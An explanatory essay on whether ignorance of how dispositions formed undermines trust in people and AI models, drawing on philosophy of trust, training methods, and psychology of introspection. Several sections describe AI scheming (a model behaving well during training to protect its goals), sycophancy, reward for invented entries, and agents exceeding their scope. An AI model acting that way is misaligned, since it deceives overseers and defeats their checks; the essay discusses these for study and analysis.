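# Does not knowing where dispositions came from undermine trust in people and in AI models?

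## Dispositions, their origins, and what trust requires

Trusting someone partly means guessing how they will behave when nobody is checking. Philosophers have long argued about how trust differs from ordinary reliance on things that work. Large language models, AI systems that learn from text and produce text in reply, raise the further question of whether it matters that nobody can fully explain how a model acquired its habits and values. The question is awkward because nobody can fully explain how a person's character formed either.

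Suppose a shop owner hires a bookkeeper she met last week. She has seen his CV and spoken to one former employer, but she knows nothing about his childhood, including whether anyone taught him not to steal. Within a month, she lets him pay suppliers on his own and checks perhaps one entry in fifty. Now suppose she gives the same accounts to a language model, with the same powers and checks, and has no idea how it came to behave as it does. If she worries about the model but not the bookkeeper, ignorance of origins cannot be the whole reason, since she has it in both cases. Either something else worries her, or the two kinds of ignorance differ.

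In both cases she depends on a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as honesty under pressure. A disposition can exist without ever showing itself. A bookkeeper who has never had the chance to steal may or may not be honest, and his ledgers will look the same either way. The provenance of a disposition is its causal history, meaning what produced it, by what process, and who shaped it. Two bookkeepers can be equally honest even if one became so because of a strict grandmother and the other because of a frightening encounter with the police at nineteen.

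### Trust and reliance

To rely on something, such as an alarm clock, is to depend on it to perform as expected, with no assumption about its motives. To trust an agent is to depend on it to do right when one cannot check everything it does. Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something else, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, but they disagree about what else it requires, and the shop owner would need to find out something different under each view.

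The least demanding accounts of trust, known as "risk-assessment" accounts, hold that people trust someone whenever they judge the risk of relying on that person to be low, whatever the person's motives.

Russell Hardin (2002), in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, based trust on a motive he called encapsulated interest. I trust you because I think you want our relationship to continue and so have your own reasons to take my interests into account. The owner would then need to know whether the bookkeeper wants to keep her as a client, which she can probably work out from his other clients and his standing in the town. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this captures only reliability. Its example is an employer who treats the women on his staff well solely so that he can go on daydreaming about them. They can rely on him to treat them well, but few would call him trustworthy. Hardin's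 account also fits a model badly. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) points out that human experts want their clients to come back, whereas the rewards of a model's success go to its developers. If anyone has a reason of Hardin's kind to take the owner's interests into account, it is the company that developed the model.

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) argues that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. Had he slept in, he would have disappointed them but not let them down, because his habits were never directed at them. Similarly, an owner who counts on her bookkeeper's fear of the auditor relies on him without trusting him. For Baier, reasonable trust requires only good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, or at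 least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. That is how people trust strangers in a library to be looking for books. This default may not extend to a model, since one might expect indifference from a program without suspecting it of malice.

Goodwill is not quite enough either. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has overstepped, even with kind intentions. In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier (1991) distinguished trustworthiness from mechanical dependability, such as that of a well-programmed robot. Trusting someone means letting them decide how best to look after something, and that takes judgement. The owner therefore needs to know whether her bookkeeper can tell which queries he should settle himself and which he should bring to her.

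Karen Jones's draft paper *From Trust to Trustworthiness* starts instead from what the concept of trustworthiness is for. People can build embankments against a river, but the river cannot take account of anyone's dependence on it. Dogs can respond to one another's signals. Humans can also notice, while deciding what to do, that someone else's plans depend on their decision. For Jones, trustworthiness is competence plus direct responsiveness to that fact. The owner would therefore want to know whether the bookkeeper takes into account that she will file her taxes using his figures without looking at them again. She could tell a model the same thing and see whether its work changes, but it is much harder to establish whether a change would show the model treating her dependence as a reason or only following a pattern from its training.

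Jones and Hardin also disagree about evidence. Hardin held that trust is irrational without evidence that the other party is trustworthy. Jones allows for trusting in the hope that it will make the other party more trustworthy, as parents do when they lend a teenager the car. This assumes that the other party can be improved by being trusted.

The conditions in these accounts concern the other party's present likely conduct, interests, goodwill and response to dependence, not its childhood. Nancy Nyquist Potter's view that full trustworthiness is a virtue comes closest to an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this view appeals only to those who think the genesis of a person's commitment matters. But "genesis" here means that the commitment comes from character rather than self-interest, so even this view does not require anyone to know how the character formed.

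Researchers who study how people use computers distinguish trust from reliance differently. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on people who seek health information from language models, explains that these researchers call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour. In experiments that the paper cites, the complexity and uncertainty of a task affected how far people relied on an AI system but not how far they trusted it. Neither measurement shows whether the system deserves to be trusted.

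### Whether anyone can trust a model at all

Some philosophers think that the owner can trust the bookkeeper but can only rely on the model. Ryan (2020) wrote *In AI We Trust* in response to a European Commission expert group that wanted people to have a relationship of trust with AI. Ryan argues that AI fails the accounts of trust based on feelings or norms, because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. AI does satisfy what Ryan calls the rational account, but Ryan regards that as reliance rather than trust. Al, in *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that trust has a specific function that is absent between people and AI systems. Sanchez, Russo and Conover (2025) locate trustworthiness in a network that includes human agents, rather than in the artefact alone. The dispute remains open, which Ferrario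 (2025) finds somewhat disheartening.

On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, Alberto Giubilini distinguishes two complaints people might be making when they say "we cannot trust AI". One is that AI gets things wrong too often. The other is that AI is a tool, and neither trust nor distrust is the right attitude to take towards a tool. He borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Holton, in which a climber can reach the top of a rock using either a rope or a companion's hand. Only the companion can betray her, even if both are equally likely to hold.

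Even if Ryan and Giubilini are right about tools, the shop owner still has to decide whether to let the model pay her suppliers with forty-nine entries in fifty unchecked, just as the climber still needs to know what weight the rope will bear. She needs reason to believe that the model is disposed to report discrepancies rather than hide them. Motive also matters, at least in the sense of what keeps the behaviour going. A bookkeeper who is honest only because he fears the auditor may stop being honest when the auditor retires. Likewise, a model whose good conduct depends on signs that somebody is checking may change when those signs disappear. The shop owner therefore needs evidence about the model's dispositions whether or not we call it trust, and we can speak of trusting a model without implying that it has feelings or could betray anyone.

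### How people and models get their dispositions

A person's dispositions come from genes, upbringing, later experience and choice. An inherited temperament may make a child cautious. Parents and teachers praise some conduct and punish other conduct, someone whose first job is in a crooked firm learns what people get away with, and an adult can resolve to be stricter than his colleagues and keep at it until it becomes a habit. These influences also affect one another. Parents treat a cautious child differently from a reckless one, for example, so it is hard to tell how much each influence contributed to a person's honesty. People's readiness to trust also depends on their past. Hardin (1992), in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argued that bad early experience can leave people less able to trust later, and so with fewer chances to gain from cooperation.

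A model's dispositions lie in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine its behaviour. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are then adjusted slightly to make the word that actually followed more probable. In an example from Carson and colleagues, a trained model will often continue "The sun rises in the" with "east", but sometimes with "morning". Over enough text, the model learns far more than vocabulary. The text contains both honest accountants and embezzlers, so a model that predicts it well can write like either.

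Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with the kind of answer the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores it. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers can repeat and mix these later stages.

Suppose a developer trains a model on bookkeeping and gives high scores to ledgers that balance. An honest correction earns a high score, but so does an invented entry that closes the gap, unless the scorer can tell them apart. Developers choose texts, examples and scores rather than writing honesty into the weights by hand. They then depend on generalisation, in which behaviour learned in some cases carries over to cases not seen in training. Carson and colleagues conclude that generative AI aims to sound convincing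 and not to be correct. This describes pretraining better than it describes reinforcement learning with a check that rewards correct answers, though such a check covers only what it can measure.

### Three senses of "unknown origin"

A disposition's origin can be unknown because its history is unrecorded, undisclosed or unexplained. An unrecorded history was never written down. An undisclosed history was recorded, but the person deciding whether to trust cannot see the record. An unexplained history has an available record, but the record does not show which parts of the history caused the disposition.

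The bookkeeper's history is mostly unrecorded. There may be school reports, a personnel file and perhaps a court record, and his sister remembers some things. But no one logged the thousands of small corrections and examples that made him careful with other people's money, and he could not reconstruct them himself. He can also withhold what does exist, and an applicant who hides a conviction clearly has an undisclosed history. Even if he handed over everything he had, most of his upbringing would still be missing.

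Because AI models are trained on computers, from stored text and by written procedures, a developer can keep a more complete record of a model's training than any parent could keep of a child's upbringing. Outsiders mostly do not get to see that record. Carson and colleagues compared what three companies had said about their products and found that OpenAI had not disclosed the exact datasets behind ChatGPT, and that Google had only partly disclosed those behind Gemini. They attributed this to commercial secrecy and fear of lawsuits, including over copyright.

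Even a developer with every document, every score and every intermediate version of the weights cannot tell just by looking at them why the model reports discrepancies. Researchers can trace some behaviour to its sources in training, within limits. Carson and colleagues make the related point about accuracy that full disclosure of data and model parameters would not make the outputs reliable, because the system would still generate text in the same way.

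The remedy depends on what is missing. If a history is undisclosed, a law can require its disclosure. Carson and colleagues noted in 2025 that, starting in 2026, California would require developers to disclose information about training data. If a history is unexplained, research is needed to explain it. There is very little anyone can do about an unrecorded childhood, and employers have had to manage without the record.

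### Opacity of reasons and opacity of origins

A process is opaque when an observer cannot follow how it works. Opacity of reasons concerns one decision, as when the shop owner asks why the model entered a restaurant bill as a travel expense and gets no answer she can rely on. Opacity of origins concerns how a disposition arose, such as how the model came to flag doubtful bills.

It is possible to know why a person or model made a particular decision without knowing where their dispositions came from, and the reverse is also possible. A bookkeeper may be able to justify every line of the ledger even though his employer knows nothing about his early life. A radiologist with thoroughly documented training may still be unable to explain why one scan looked wrong. Information that helps with one kind of opacity may do nothing for the other. The bookkeeper's employer cannot learn where his scruples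 came from by reading a clear account of last month's entries. If she used an AI model instead, a full history of its training would not explain why it filed a restaurant bill under travel.

Much of the debate fails to separate questions about workings, reasons and origins. In *Why humans can't trust AI*, Bailey (2023) calls AI "alien" because people have little insight into it, which is a complaint about its workings. Bailey then says that humans can predict one another because they share the same human experience, which is a point about origins. The first claim does not establish the second, so each needs its own support. Carson and colleagues report the philosopher Ross's argument that demanding transparency from AI applies a double standard, because people rightly defer to human experts without understanding them. That defence concerns reasons, and does not address the worry that experts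 grew up as human beings among other human beings and models did not.

Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, discusses a recent exchange between Baron and Fan that needs the same care. Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable AI system if they have a sound inductive basis, roughly enough good evidence from past cases. Fan replies that the system's opacity rules this out, and Robertson thinks Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. "Unexplainable" here most naturally means that people can't explain how the system reaches its outputs. Extending Fan's objection to unknown origins requires a further argument, since the shop owner could follow every decision her bookkeeper makes and still know nothing about his childhood.

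## The case that a model of unknown origins cannot be trusted

The shop owner checks one entry in fifty. The case against trusting her model concerns the other forty-nine, and it would apply even if the model had never made a mistake. The argument runs as follows:

1. Reasonable trust in an agent requires grounds for expecting good conduct in cases that nobody has observed.
2. Good conduct in the observed cases fits many different dispositions, and some of these would lead to bad conduct in the unobserved cases.
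3. With people, general knowledge of how humans develop makes most of the bad candidates unlikely.
4. With models, nobody has that knowledge, and nothing else does the same job.
5. So nobody has reasonable grounds for trusting a model beyond the cases already observed.

The first premise follows from what trust is. The gap between observed and unobserved cases matters most when testing would be dangerous. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as the central difficulty in making advanced AI safe. If people's safety depends on an AI system refusing a chance to take control, they can only find out whether it would refuse by giving it that chance.

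Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows why good conduct may not close the gap. Suppose the bookkeeper is either honest or an opportunist who behaves well only when he knows that the owner will check. Then:

odds that he is honest, after a clean record = odds before × (chance that an honest bookkeeper leaves a clean record ÷ chance that an opportunist does)

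An opportunist who always knows which entries the owner will check leaves as clean a record as an honest bookkeeper. The fraction in brackets is then one, so the odds do not change. If the owner initially thought that one bookkeeper in fifty was an opportunist, she should still put the chance at one in fifty after a spotless year. She may be content with that, because she based her starting figure on a lifetime among people. According to the argument, she has no meaningful starting figure for a model. Unannounced checks would help in both cases, but only if the bookkeeper or the model cannot predict them.

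### An eight-year-old hires a chief executive

Ajeya Cotra, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), asks readers to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and has no trusted adult to turn to. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would, even when to visit the dentist. The fortune attracts many applicants. The child sees no résumés, cannot check references, and must rely on whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can devise. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever pleases the child now or satisfies the letter of the instructions, or "schemers", who want the company for their own purposes.

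The child could ask the candidates to explain their plans and pick the explanation that makes the most sense. But an eight-year-old cannot tell a sound investment plan from a ruinous one that sounds good, so a sycophant may win, and a schemer will say whatever gets the job. The child could instead make some decisions as examples and hire the candidate whose decisions are most similar. But an adult who really made decisions like an eight-year-old would soon ruin the company, and a schemer can imitate the child until the job is secure. The child could also let several candidates run the company for a while and keep the one who got the best results. This tests performance, but the child would judge it by feeling happy and by the bank balance. A sycophant can keep both up for a few months at the expense of later years, and a schemer can do an excellent job until the trial ends.

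Hiring in this story stands for training. Cotra describes training as a search through a huge space of possible models for one that scores well, with the trainers judging mainly by outward behaviour. The search can produce a model that nobody had in mind. Cotra gives the example of an invented object, the "thneeb", which is always red in the training pictures. Most people would identify a new thneeb by its shape, but a neural network would probably use colour. Nobody could tell the difference during training, because both rules give a perfect score. The network would not have made an error either, since nothing in the pictures showed which rule the trainers wanted.

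The story is persuasive partly because the child has no résumés or references to show where the candidates came from, and partly because an eight-year-old can't recognise a good plan or set a hard test. It also assumes that some candidates are schemers and that the child will hand over nearly everything, perhaps for good. Those assumptions have little to do with the candidates' origins or the child's judgement.

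Full résumés might not help the child much, because an eight-year-old cannot tell a distinguished career from a disastrous one that the applicant describes well. An experienced board of directors in the child's place would reject most of the sycophants even without résumés. Cotra's example of a sycophantic model is a financial adviser that learns to put customers into Ponzi schemes because the returns look so good, and competent directors would ask where such returns came from. They would have more trouble with a schemer who ran the company well throughout the trial, since they would have nothing to object to. They would want to know about the candidate's previous jobs and the reasons for leaving them, but this would help only if the schemer had already tried something similar.

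Ignorance of origins therefore matters most when dealing with schemers. The shop owner is also more like the board than the child. She understands ledgers, can cap what the model pays out, and can stop using it at any time. Users lose this advantage as models become more capable than they are. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that it is becoming harder to understand exactly how capable AI is as it surpasses humans in more respects.

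If a trial cannot tell saints from schemers, how worried the child should be depends on how many of the applicants are saints, which the story leaves open. Cotra reports that optimists expect training to find honest models easily, while pessimists expect it to find schemers more easily. Many optimists also doubt that models will have long-term goals, and a model without any would have no reason to scheme. Cotra gives a hypothetical example of how a schemer might arise. A model that designs drugs first acquires a drive to understand chemistry, because understanding chemistry nearly always led to better drugs. Later it learns enough about the world to recognise that it is in training, and it then designs drugs exactly as its trainers wish so that they will not train the drive away. Cotra acknowledges that most people's arguments about how likely all this is rest on intuitions they find hard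 to put into words.

### Whether cues of trustworthiness carry over

Employers who have no references can still interview an applicant, and many believe they learn a lot from the impression the applicant makes. In his 2026 essay *Reasons not to trust AI*, David Krueger argues that such impressions are informative about people but not about models. Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about AI's risks, wrote the essay because he was annoyed by people who conclude from behaviour alone that AI is more trustworthy than humans.

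Krueger thinks that evolution tuned the human sense of trust to subtle cues that most people find hard to fake. Most people get nervous when they lie, for example, and such "tells" may have evolved together with the ability to notice them. A model has no such evolutionary history, so a trustworthy manner is not evidence that it is trustworthy, as it would be in a person. Krueger extends the point to other inferences from a sample of someone's behaviour, such as inferring from a pass in the bar exam that a candidate is fit to practise law.

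Research on lie detection gives little support to the claim about tells. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, typically from statements lasting about 52 seconds. Half the statements were usually lies, so guessing would have scored 50%. The judges averaged 54%. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, as they tended to believe what they heard. Where truths and lies were equally common, statements judged to be honest were true about 54% of the time, only about four percentage points more often than statements overall.

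Science News' *Lie defectives* reports a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which found that experienced judges were no better than inexperienced ones at detecting lies, and that the best individual scores, about 75%, were no higher than lucky guessing would produce. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond, concludes that people's intuitive judgements mostly follow behaviour that does go with lying, but that this behaviour differs too little between liars and truth-tellers. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous. Krueger's example of the nervous liar may owe more to that belief than to how liars behave.

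Bond and DePaulo resist the conclusion that people are hopeless at detecting lies. Truths seemed more honest than lies by about 0.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the typical effect in social psychology. Their judges had no special tools and little time. The meta-analysis also excluded studies in which speaker and judge already knew each other, so it is little evidence about the impression the shop owner forms of her bookkeeper over a year in the same office. But an employer who trusts a stranger after a half-hour interview probably learns little from his face and is more likely relying on the fact that most people in most jobs do not steal. That is also knowledge about people, so the case against trusting models can still draw on the contrast between what we know about people and what we know about models, though it cannot rely much on tells.

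Krueger has a better point about training. Models learn from human text and human approval, so they learn to produce a considerate manner. Krueger cites sycophancy, models' tendency to please people or hide inconvenient truths, as evidence that this manner can mislead. By Bayes' rule, a reassuring manner is evidence of a good disposition only if models with bad dispositions show it less often, and this kind of training encourages all models to show it. People learn to be charming too, but nobody has graded the bookkeeper's tone thousands of times and adjusted his brain after each grade. Training also rewards some things that are harder to fake than manners. If the score depends on whether the ledger matches the bank's own records, getting the ledger right may be the easiest way to score well.

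Krueger adds that developers have their own interests, which we should expect to drive how a model behaves. This would be a reason for caution even if the developer published every detail of the training. The owner might still suspect the model of steering her towards its developer's paid services, just as she might suspect a bookkeeper recommended by her bank of favouring the bank. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, concluded in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that nobody can trust code they did not wholly write themselves. Hardly anyone could meet that standard for a language model, or even for a spreadsheet.

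### Grown rather than designed

Krueger thinks the main reason to trust AI is that researchers can look at the computations behind a model's output, even if they struggle to understand them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think researchers have barely begun to understand these computations. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare language models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in the program meant and predicted what changing it would do. Nobody can do that for a language model, because its numbers came from training, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as grown rather than crafted. They estimate that people understand language models less than a thousandth as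 well as Deep Blue's engineers understood Deep Blue, but admit that they did not calculate the figure.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge progress. In 2024, many models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined a small model making this mistake and found strong internal activity associated with dates and Bible verses, for which 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but he and Soares point out that fixing such a fault in a five-line program would have been trivial. The demonstration also explained one wrong answer without showing how the model came to confuse decimals with dates.

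The companies that build these systems describe them in much the same way. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria. Pachocki adds that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence, so we cannot assume that it will generalise from human principles as a human would. He gives the example of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, in which the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that were out of scope and went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. We would expect a person who took the rule seriously to have hesitated over the other actions too.

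Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* that a good upbringing works on children because of what human brains are like to begin with. Kindness and talk of the golden rule act on drives that children already have. The Soviet Union tried to produce a selfless new kind of citizen and failed, they argue, because human nature could not be changed that much. An AI given a similar upbringing in a human kindergarten would respond differently from the children. It might learn to imitate a kind person without becoming kind, just as a model can imitate a drunk without becoming drunk.

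This is the best support for the claim that we have something for people that we lack for models, and it also shows what is missing. The shop owner has a rough general sense of how childhoods turn into adults, picked up from living among people and being one. A developer with a complete training log has no comparable sense of how training shapes a model. Pachocki writes that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists for models, and that one is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI. If so, publishing the log would not remove the worry.

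People rely on many things they have grown or discovered without fully understanding them. A commenter on the forum post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* groups trained models with plant varieties and most medicines, because it is hard to explain why any of them behave as they do. Patients take such medicines because trials have shown that they work. The comparison is limited, because a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do.

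Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), answering critics of their own work in AI, object that Yudkowsky and Soares support the thesis of their book, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, with vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. This is a serious objection to that thesis, which needs a positive reason to expect bad motives. It is weaker against the case for distrust, which requires only that nobody can tell what motives training has produced.

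### Whether strange motives have to be dangerous

Carlsmith replies in detail to Yudkowsky and Soares in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), which he wrote shortly before he started work at Anthropic. He is not sure that models are as alien as they suppose. Because pretraining uses so much human writing, a model acquires concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, and these may then shape its motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not make early humans care about genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count bizarre behaviour by chatbots as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not count good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that it is easy. He adds that models had so far misbehaved mostly for reasons that people could recognise, such as completing a task.

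He nevertheless finds it plausible that models have strange motives, and asks what would follow. Image classifiers process pictures in a somewhat alien way, and doctored images that would not fool a person can fool them, but they still recognise cats in photographs unlike those they trained on. Motives might work similarly. One AI might care about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a concept that leads to the same conduct in every training case and test but differs from honesty somewhere else. The schmonest AI is safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets, or if it does nothing catastrophic where they disagree. People differ in this way too. Bob and Sally may both care deeply about honesty and disagree about some far-fetched cases, but that does not mean Bob will lie the next time something unusual happens.

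How much error in an AI's motives is tolerable depends on what those motives have to do. Carlsmith accepts that an AI that remade the world according to its own values would need almost exactly the right ones. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and reject any option that involves seizing power, and he suspects that a slightly wrong concept is less dangerous in such AIs. He compares recognising a cat in a new photograph with creating the most catlike image possible. A concept of "cat" that is good enough for the first task could produce something very odd in the second.

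This reply also answers the objection that many dispositions are compatible with the same good conduct. Carlsmith thinks much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry amounts to the claim that training cannot secure good behaviour in new cases because too many functions fit the limited data. If that were reason enough, image classifiers should also fail on new photographs, and mostly they don't. We cannot infer which dispositions training tends to produce just from knowing that many are compatible with a record. Experience with trained systems gives us some evidence about that even without a theory, much as the shop owner's experience of bookkeepers gives her some evidence about them without a theory of child development. So it is too strong to say that nothing can do for AI models what knowledge of human development does for people.

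Carlsmith concedes that strange motives make it harder for humans to predict what a model will do in a given case, and that we would be more confident in a classifier if we knew it recognised cats as we do. He also accepts that AIs that could destroy the world must meet a far higher standard than software that sorts photographs. The comparison with classifiers fails for scheming, because no classifier does well on test photographs in order to mislead people about how it will treat the next batch. Carlsmith treats scheming as a separate problem that developers must solve first, and says he is very worried about it. He calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien drives, and hopes less capable AIs can help researchers find an alternative.

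His reply helps the shop owner more than it helps someone deciding whether to put a superhuman model in charge of something irreplaceable. If she picks entries at random and the model cannot tell which ones she will check, a year of clean entries is evidence in its favour, however odd its motive. But she cannot say which unusual invoice would reveal the difference between honesty and schmonesty, whereas with a human bookkeeper she could at least make an educated guess.

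## The case that people are just as opaque and are trusted anyway

Bailey's essay *Why humans can't trust AI*, which Scientific American reprinted as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, relies heavily on the claim that nobody can see how an AI system reaches its decisions. In September 2023 Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, responded by republishing the essay with "human" in place of "AI". In his version, *Why humans can't trust humans*, Downes warns that humans are alien minds with trillions of parameters. If a child runs into the road, nobody can look inside the human driver afterwards to find out why they swerved or failed to swerve.

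Bailey argues that we cannot trust AI systems because we cannot see inside them. We cannot see inside people either, so by the same reasoning, nobody could trust anybody. Anyone who trusts a colleague or a doctor therefore needs another reason for treating AI differently.

In several places, though, Downes had to change more than one word. Bailey writes that a human driver could explain the decision afterwards, and that this supports trust. Downes writes that the driver's rationalisation supports trust "falsely", which is a psychological claim that needs evidence. Where Bailey writes that AI does not adjust its behaviour to how others perceive it, Downes writes that a human often doesn't either, which is hard to believe of people who work with others. Bailey also says that shared experience makes people largely predictable to one another, while Downes can say only that it makes some people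 predictable to some others. The substitution defeats the argument from hidden workings but does little to weaken the argument from shared experience. It also gives no reason to trust a model, since two equally inscrutable agents might both be untrustworthy.

### The double-standard argument

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, had already made a careful version of the same comparison. They were writing about software that helps to decide such things as loans, bail and parole. One of their targets was a committee of the UK House of Lords, which had said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues agree that people should have a right to an explanation. They disagree about what kind of explanation it should be, and argue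 from five premises:

1. People justify decisions by giving practical reasons, meaning the beliefs and aims that counted in favour of them. Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she had overspent and is saving for a house. Nobody expects her to describe her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance, in contrast to explaining it by a thing's design or its physics.
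2. The processes that actually produce human decisions are largely hidden. People who assess loans or the risk of reoffending rely on hunches and first impressions, and often make up their reasons afterwards. Appeal courts can do little about this, because they are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was credible.
3. We accept practical reasons from people anyway, even when somebody's liberty is at stake.
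4. AI systems can provide something comparable. An insurer's system could tell a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night.
5. The standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake, regardless of whether a person or a machine decides.

If all this is right, people apply a double standard when they demand an account of an AI system's inner workings but accept ordinary reasons from other people. Zerilli and colleagues add that this double standard could keep the most capable systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

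They allow one exception. If AI became much more accurate and less biased than people, it would probably be right to hold it to a stricter standard. They reject two other reasons for stricter rules. The first is that one algorithm can affect millions of people, which they say is also true of a supreme court. The second is that nobody can punish an algorithm. They argue that people need the threat of punishment because their motives can lead them astray, whereas nothing can tempt a machine to behave badly. This argument fits the decision tools of 2018 better than language models, because training can reward a bookkeeping model for inventing entries, and that is similar enough to temptation to weaken the argument.

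Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that an algorithm should be able to help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this serves fairness and trust better than transparency does. If a model files a shop owner's restaurant bill under travel, she can check that the receipt dates from a business trip without knowing how the model reached its decision. This standard works well for decisions that people can check on their merits, but less well for a forecast that a prisoner will reoffend, because the facts that would confirm it haven't happened yet.

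### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the source of much of the evidence that people don't know why they decide as they do. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair nearly four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position might have mattered, almost everyone said it hadn't.

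In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted a similar effect when the experimenters showed it to them afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own reactions as an onlooker would, by working out what would plausibly have caused them. These explanations tend to be right only when the real cause is conspicuous and plausible.

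Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and they said their studies could not show that people are never accurate. They also admitted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that many readers have misinterpreted the stocking study as showing that introspection is untrustworthy. The study is also an odd case because there was no real difference in quality for the shoppers to report.

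Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said it was because of the woman's dark hair. Independent raters found the explanations of switched choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as those of real ones.

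Johansson and Hall's team call this effect choice blindness. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) also found it with jam and tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the experimenters replaced cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit.

These experiments show that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. It doesn't follow that explanations of real choices are equally baseless, although Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility. Some of their participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so they evidently remembered something true about that choice.

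More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues reported five studies with 1,144 people in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine respects, such as size and kitchen quality. They then said how much weight they had given to each. The average correlation between these answers and the weights that best accounted for their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films (1 would be perfect agreement). Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and could earn money by guessing the weights correctly, were less accurate, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour. Participants were less reliable about the shortcuts they had used,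 such as considering only one feature. People who had used a particular shortcut were only about twice as likely to report it as people who had not.

People seem to know a good deal about how they weigh the features of a flat, but very little about how a product's position or a stranger's warmth affects them. Hiring and sentencing involve both kinds of influence. The claim that human decisions are largely hidden is too strong as a general rule, but it is often true where prejudice is the worry.

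Other experiments measured how well people think they understand one another. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable*, describes a series by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues. Participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm judging a defendant's risk of reoffending, looking for disease in an MRI scan, or choosing whom to hire from video interviews. Those who read about the human expert said they understood the process better. Another group had to explain how the expert or algorithm would decide before rating their understanding. They gave lower ratings for both, but the drop was larger for the human expert, and in some cases the gap between the two disappeared.

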